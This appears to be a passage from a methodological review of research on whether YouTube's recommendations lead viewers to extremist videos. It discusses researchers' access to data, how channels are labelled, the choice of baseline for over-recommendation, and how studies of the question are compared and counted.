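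In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) ran identical queries over 12 weeks and also got very inconsistent results. This matters most for recommendation audits that use API searches to choose training or seed videos. Two teams that enter the same search terms a few months apart could start from different videos, and the choice of seed can change the result. Studies that begin with a list of channels are less affected, because the API can list a channel's videos directly. A search today is also a poor measure of how much far-right video was available in 2018.

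Popularity is also becoming harder to compare over time. Under a change that Google announced in August 2026, YouTube counts a view as soon as a video starts to play, even if it starts automatically. A new version of Chandio and colleagues' study would therefore mix views counted under the old and new rules.

YouTube has run a programme for academic researchers since July 2022. *How it works* promises them expanded access to public information about videos anywhere on the site, but this doesn't include what YouTube recommended to anyone. The *Program Terms & Conditions* forbid researchers to pass the data to third parties, which makes their work hard for another team to check. Researchers must try to send YouTube a copy of each publication at least seven days before it is published, though the company has no say over the content.

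A separate Google programme for researchers at institutions in the European Union may be more useful for studying recommendations. It gives approved applicants "permission for limited scraping" of YouTube, which means they may use programs to copy information from its pages. Google doesn't specify on the application page whether this includes recommendations or how many pages a researcher may copy.

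Researchers who collect data from YouTube without permission risk being blocked. McGrady, Zuckerman and Zheng (2025) report in *AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research* that YouTube blocked the computers they used at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to collect random samples of videos. Someone at Google had warned them that the company would probably crack down on scraping because AI companies were copying videos to train their models.

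YouTube's own records of what it showed people and what they clicked could settle more of the argument. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to such records. Ohme and Seiling (2026) explain in *Finally, Access* that Article 40(12) of the law covers public data, while Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request non-public data, including logs of what a platform showed its users. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, so a request about what Americans saw in 2016 would be hard to justify.

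Google's *Researcher engagement* lists the YouTube data available under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act as information about videos, channels, comments and playlists. Most of this is already public through the API, and the list doesn't mention recommendations. Researchers can request unlisted data, but they have to infer what the company holds. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called the platforms' lists highly superficial in a keynote, which the media scholar Axel Bruns summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

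Researchers have been able to apply for platform data since late October 2025. National regulators review the applications, and the Irish regulator decides most of them because so many of the companies have their European base in Ireland. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator refused in February 2026 because the application failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants were independent of commercial interests. The European Commission (2026) counted 49 applications across all platforms by 19 May. According to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, regulators had not approved any by 16 September.

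## What counts as extreme and as over-recommended

Even with complete logs of YouTube's recommendations, researchers would still have to decide which videos are extreme and how many recommendations of those videos are too many. The main studies use different standards for both, which explains much of their disagreement.

### Channels that people have judged

In most of the studies, a video counts as extreme if it comes from a channel on a list of extreme channels. Someone labeled each channel after watching some of its videos, and the label applies to every video on the channel. The Golden One, for instance, is on the alt-right list, but most of its early videos were about working out and video games.

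Ribeiro and colleagues told their two labellers to look at each channel's most popular videos and watch at least five minutes in total. The two agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 67.5 to 82.5. They could choose the Intellectual Dark Web, the alt-lite, the alt-right or none of these. If they had picked at random and used all four options equally often, they would have agreed a quarter of the time, so a rough correction for chance is

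(0.756 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.67

This level of agreement is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is respectable for groups with such unclear boundaries, but two people who knew these channels well still disagreed at first about one in four of them.

The two original lists also used different labelling rules. Ribeiro and colleagues encouraged their labellers to search the internet for a creator's name before deciding. Ledwich and Zaitsev wanted labellers to judge a channel by its own content and ignore what others said about it. Ledwich and Zaitsev gave Stefan Molyneux the harsher label, although their rule might be expected to produce milder ones. Ribeiro and colleagues counted Ben Shapiro and PragerU as Intellectual Dark Web, while Ledwich and Zaitsev used them as examples of religious conservatives.

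Lists also go out of date. Of the 290 extremist channels that Chen and colleagues compiled, only 213 were still on YouTube in January 2021. If a banned creator came back under a new, unlisted name, the study would have treated the new channel as ordinary.

### The same labels in study after study

Ledwich and Zaitsev consulted Ribeiro and colleagues' list when choosing channels but made their own labels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues then merged the two sets of labels for their study of browsing records, and Ibrahim and colleagues used the merged categories for their accounts on phones.

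Chen and colleagues' list of alternative channels had 388 entries before they removed duplicates, of which 364 came from Ribeiro's and Ledwich's teams and 24 from Rebecca Lewis's report. Haroon and colleagues also took their 4,150 "problematic" channels from earlier lists, using categories from the same two teams. The original lists are far too short to supply that many, so most presumably come from a later, larger version of Ledwich's.

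Chen and colleagues' extremist list is more independent. The journalist Aaron Sankin contributed the most channels, 157, and had drawn on lists from anti-extremism groups and one from Stormfront, a white supremacist website. Just over a third of the channels on the final list appeared in at least two sources.

Chen and colleagues write that they replicated Hosseinmardi and colleagues' findings about the size of the audience, and that this shows their own study is robust. The agreement does show that two groups of people, recorded in different years with different software, watched these channels in similar ways. But a channel that Ribeiro's or Ledwich's team mislabelled could distort both studies in the same direction, so the agreement doesn't show that the channels belong on the lists.

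### How much depends on Joe Rogan

Joe Rogan's podcast has guests with a wide range of political beliefs, and its audience is so large that how researchers label it affects whole categories. Rogan's channels received about half the views of the 16 most-watched Intellectual Dark Web channels in Ribeiro and colleagues' data. The two largest channels in Ledwich and Zaitsev's "Anti-SJW" group are also his.

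In Chen and colleagues' study, Joe Rogan's channel appears on all three of the lists that make up the alternative category. It accounted for 11.8 per cent of visits to alternative channels and 21.8 per cent of time spent on them (26 per cent in another version of the paper). By the study's definition, a person who subscribed to no alternative channel and clicked from a cookery video to a Rogan interview with a comedian would have gone down a rabbit hole. Of the 3.0 per cent of participants who went down one, about two-thirds reached alternative channels but no extremist ones, so excluding Rogan's channel from the category could noticeably change that figure.

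One argument for including Rogan is that some hosts in this group invite far-right guests and let them talk with little challenge, which is the route to radicalisation that Lewis described. But for concerns about recommendations of white nationalists, the figures for extremist channels are more relevant, and they don't depend on whether Rogan is included.

### Partisan videos and extreme ones

Other studies replace the labels with scores based mainly on who shares a video on Twitter or Reddit. Scores can cover far more of YouTube than a few people could watch.

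But a video with a strongly partisan score need not be extreme. Suppose a senator gives a speech about tax cuts, and the people who tweet it follow 95 right-wing landmark accounts and 5 left-wing ones. By Haroon and colleagues' formula, its slant is 0.9, well inside "very right". An extreme video can also count as centrist. If a white nationalist's video spreads partly because people post it to denounce it, and those who tweet it follow 45 right-wing landmarks and 55 left-wing ones, its slant is −0.1. Brown and colleagues' method offers some protection against this, because they dropped posts that Reddit members had voted down.

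The cut-off for "far right" can also be relative. In the bot experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, it is two standard deviations to the right of the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2 per cent of videos would lie beyond that point even on a site with nothing more radical than a party conference. The scores aren't wholly independent of the lists either, since the researchers who made them checked them against existing lists of left- and right-wing channels. (They also asked crowd workers, who agreed with the scores more than 80 per cent of the time.)

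Neither method has produced much evidence about the far left. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing records, the far-left community was 0.002 per cent of users, or about six people in the panel in a given month. The paper puts their chance of being in the far-right community a month later at 3 per cent, which is higher than the figure for anti-woke viewers but amounts to at most nine moves over four years. The researchers left the far left out of several analyses because the group was so small. Haroon and colleagues included socialist channels on their problematic list. Ledwich and Zaitsev's examples of the socialist label include the Marxist economist Richard Wolff, so he seems to count towards the same total as QAnon.

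Most of the evidence is also American and in English. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), an exception, studied religious hatred in Arabic videos and reports that 31 per cent of the videos recommended beside hateful ones were also hateful. Searches for videos about Shia Muslims and atheists brought up many hateful results too. Chen and colleagues' figure for recommendations beside extremist videos was somewhat higher, at 41.1 per cent, but the two are only loosely comparable because Chen and colleagues labelled channels rather than individual videos.

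### Four baselines

Suppose everyone agreed on which videos are extreme. To say that YouTube recommends them too much, a researcher still has to compare their share of recommendations with something:

1. Their share of all the videos on the site.
2. Their share of all views.
3. Their share of what YouTube shows a similar viewer elsewhere on the site, such as beside a different video or on an account with a different history.
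4. Their share of what the same viewer would choose unaided.

Dividing the share of recommendations by the baseline gives a ratio, and anything above 1 is over-recommendation by that standard.

A hypothetical conservative viewer sees 1,000 YouTube suggestions in a month, of which 30, or 3 per cent, are for white nationalist videos. In this example, such videos make up 6 per cent of everything on the site, because their makers upload constantly, but only 1 per cent of views. They make up 1.5 per cent of the suggestions shown to another conservative with a similar history who is watching gardening videos that month. If YouTube recommended nothing, the first viewer would look for white nationalist videos himself, and they would make up 10 per cent of what he watched.

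The same 30 suggestions are then half the number expected from white nationalism's share of videos, three times the number expected from its share of views, twice the number the gardening viewer gets, and less than a third of the number the man would choose. Depending on the baseline, researchers could correctly report that YouTube amplifies white nationalism threefold or that it restrains it.

Each baseline has a weakness. A channel can raise its share of the site's videos by uploading videos that nobody watches. Shares of views already reflect past recommendations, so if YouTube had promoted a channel for years, its large audience would make further promotion look proportionate. A comparison with a similar viewer shows that the system responds to some difference between the two, but both may be getting too many extreme recommendations. The last baseline comes closest to showing what YouTube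 causes, but researchers can't observe it directly, and the viewer's taste may come from old recommendations. None of the four will satisfy someone who thinks YouTube should never recommend a white nationalist.

Something like the invented example happens in Chen and colleagues' data. Beside extremist videos, alternative and extremist channels had a share of recommendations about fifteen times their share of all views, but viewers clicked on a more extreme selection still. (Their clicks aren't unaided choices, because they could pick only from what was on the page.)

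### The main studies side by side

The baseline is often implicit, so readers have to infer it from each study's comparison. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing study has no recommendations to compare, so its "baseline" entry in the table lists the evidence they used instead.

| Study | Data | Account | Where on YouTube | Label | Baseline | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments to 2018; recommendations May to July 2019 | None | Sidebar, channel lists | Channel list | Paths from other groups of channels | Many alt-right commenters came from milder channels; sidebar almost never led there |
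| Ledwich and Zaitsev | Late 2019 | None | Sidebar | Channel list | Share of views | Extremist channels lost traffic |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues (browsing) | 2016 to 2019 | Real people | Not recorded | Merged lists | Viewing on other sites, position in session | No drift to the far right within sessions |
| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | Real people | Sidebar | Combined lists | Recommendations beside other videos | 3.0% of people went down a rabbit hole |
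| Brown and colleagues | October to December 2020 | Real accounts, fixed clicks | Sidebar | Reddit and text score | Other participants' recommendations | 14 of 527 people in a rabbit hole; slight drift right |
| Haroon and colleagues | 2021 and 2022 | Trained browsers | Homepage, up next | Twitter score, combined lists | Start of trail, other puppets | Listed channels rose from 1.2% to 2.5% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | December 2022 to January 2023 | New accounts | Homepage | Merged lists | Number of videos | Almost no movement from Right to Far Right |
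| Hosseinmardi and colleagues (bots) | Early 2023 | Bots with real histories | Sidebar, homepage | Reddit score | The viewer's own choices | Recommendations less partisan than viewers' choices |

### The missing years

Every direct record of recommendations in the table dates from after January 2019, when YouTube began to reduce recommendations of borderline content. The table's evidence from earlier years consists of comments and browsing records, which show what people did but not what YouTube recommended to them. Roose's article and Tufekci's essay are about those earlier years.

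Some older studies did look at recommendations. O'Callaghan's team examined extreme-right channels in 2013 and 2015. In 2018, Schmitt and others found that a viewer could get from counter-extremism videos to extremist ones within two clicks, according to Yesilada and Lewandowsky. These studies started from extremist videos or videos about extremism, so they don't show what YouTube would have recommended to someone who watched the evening news.

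The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a study of conspiracy videos by Marc Faddoul, Hany Farid and Guillaume Chaslot (the former YouTube programmer). They found that YouTube recommended these videos less often as the study went on, though people who started from one could still get more of them. This supports YouTube's account of its changes, but only for conspiracy theories, which the company had said it would target. Recommendations of white nationalist videos may have changed differently.

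YouTube may have led many more people from news to white nationalism in 2016 than in 2020, or it may never have led many. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing records put some limit on the first possibility. The far-right community in their panel was tiny and didn't grow after the end of 2016, so if recommendations were bringing in many new viewers every month, roughly as many must have been leaving. But a few thousand newcomers nationwide would have been a handful of people in the panel, too few to notice.

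### Why counting studies misleads

For their systematic review, Yesilada and Lewandowsky searched for research in late 2020, found 1,187 candidates and kept 23 studies. Fourteen implicated the recommender in leading people to problematic content, seven had mixed results, and two did not implicate it. Of the seven studies of extremist content, six implicated it.

Six out of seven is weaker evidence for the rabbit hole than it sounds, because five of the six studies are about what the review calls filter bubbles, in which someone who watches extremist videos gets recommendations for more of them. The sixth is the study of videos made to counter extremism. Two of the five are by O'Callaghan's team, and a third is Chen and colleagues' early report for the Anti-Defamation League.

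The review puts studies of routes from innocuous videos to extreme ones in a group called "radicalising content". This group bears most directly on Tufekci's claim, and it contains only two studies. Ledwich and Zaitsev found no such route. Ribeiro and colleagues found one through the channel lists but not through recommended videos.

The total of 14 out of 23 is even harder to interpret, because it also includes studies of vaccines, climate change and videos unsuitable for children. Only four of the 23 took personalisation into account. Yesilada and Lewandowsky assumed that all the studies were of equal quality. They did not combine the results into a single estimate through a meta-analysis, because the designs and outcomes varied too much. They also warned that it is hard to describe the recommender accurately "in a single headline".

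Summaries of the same study can give different figures. Yesilada and Lewandowsky report an 18.8 per cent chance of meeting at least one video about incels (men who blame women and society for their lack of a partner) within five steps of a harmless video. Haroon and colleagues cite the same research for a 6.3 per cent chance of meeting problematic recommendations from a moderate start. The two figures presumably measure different things, but a reader would get a very different impression of the risk depending on which one they saw.

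*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) found the same confusion across 144 studies of many kinds of recommender, including at least twelve definitions of "polarisation". It separates filter bubbles, where people see content that matches their existing preferences, from radicalisation, where the content or the person moves towards an extreme.
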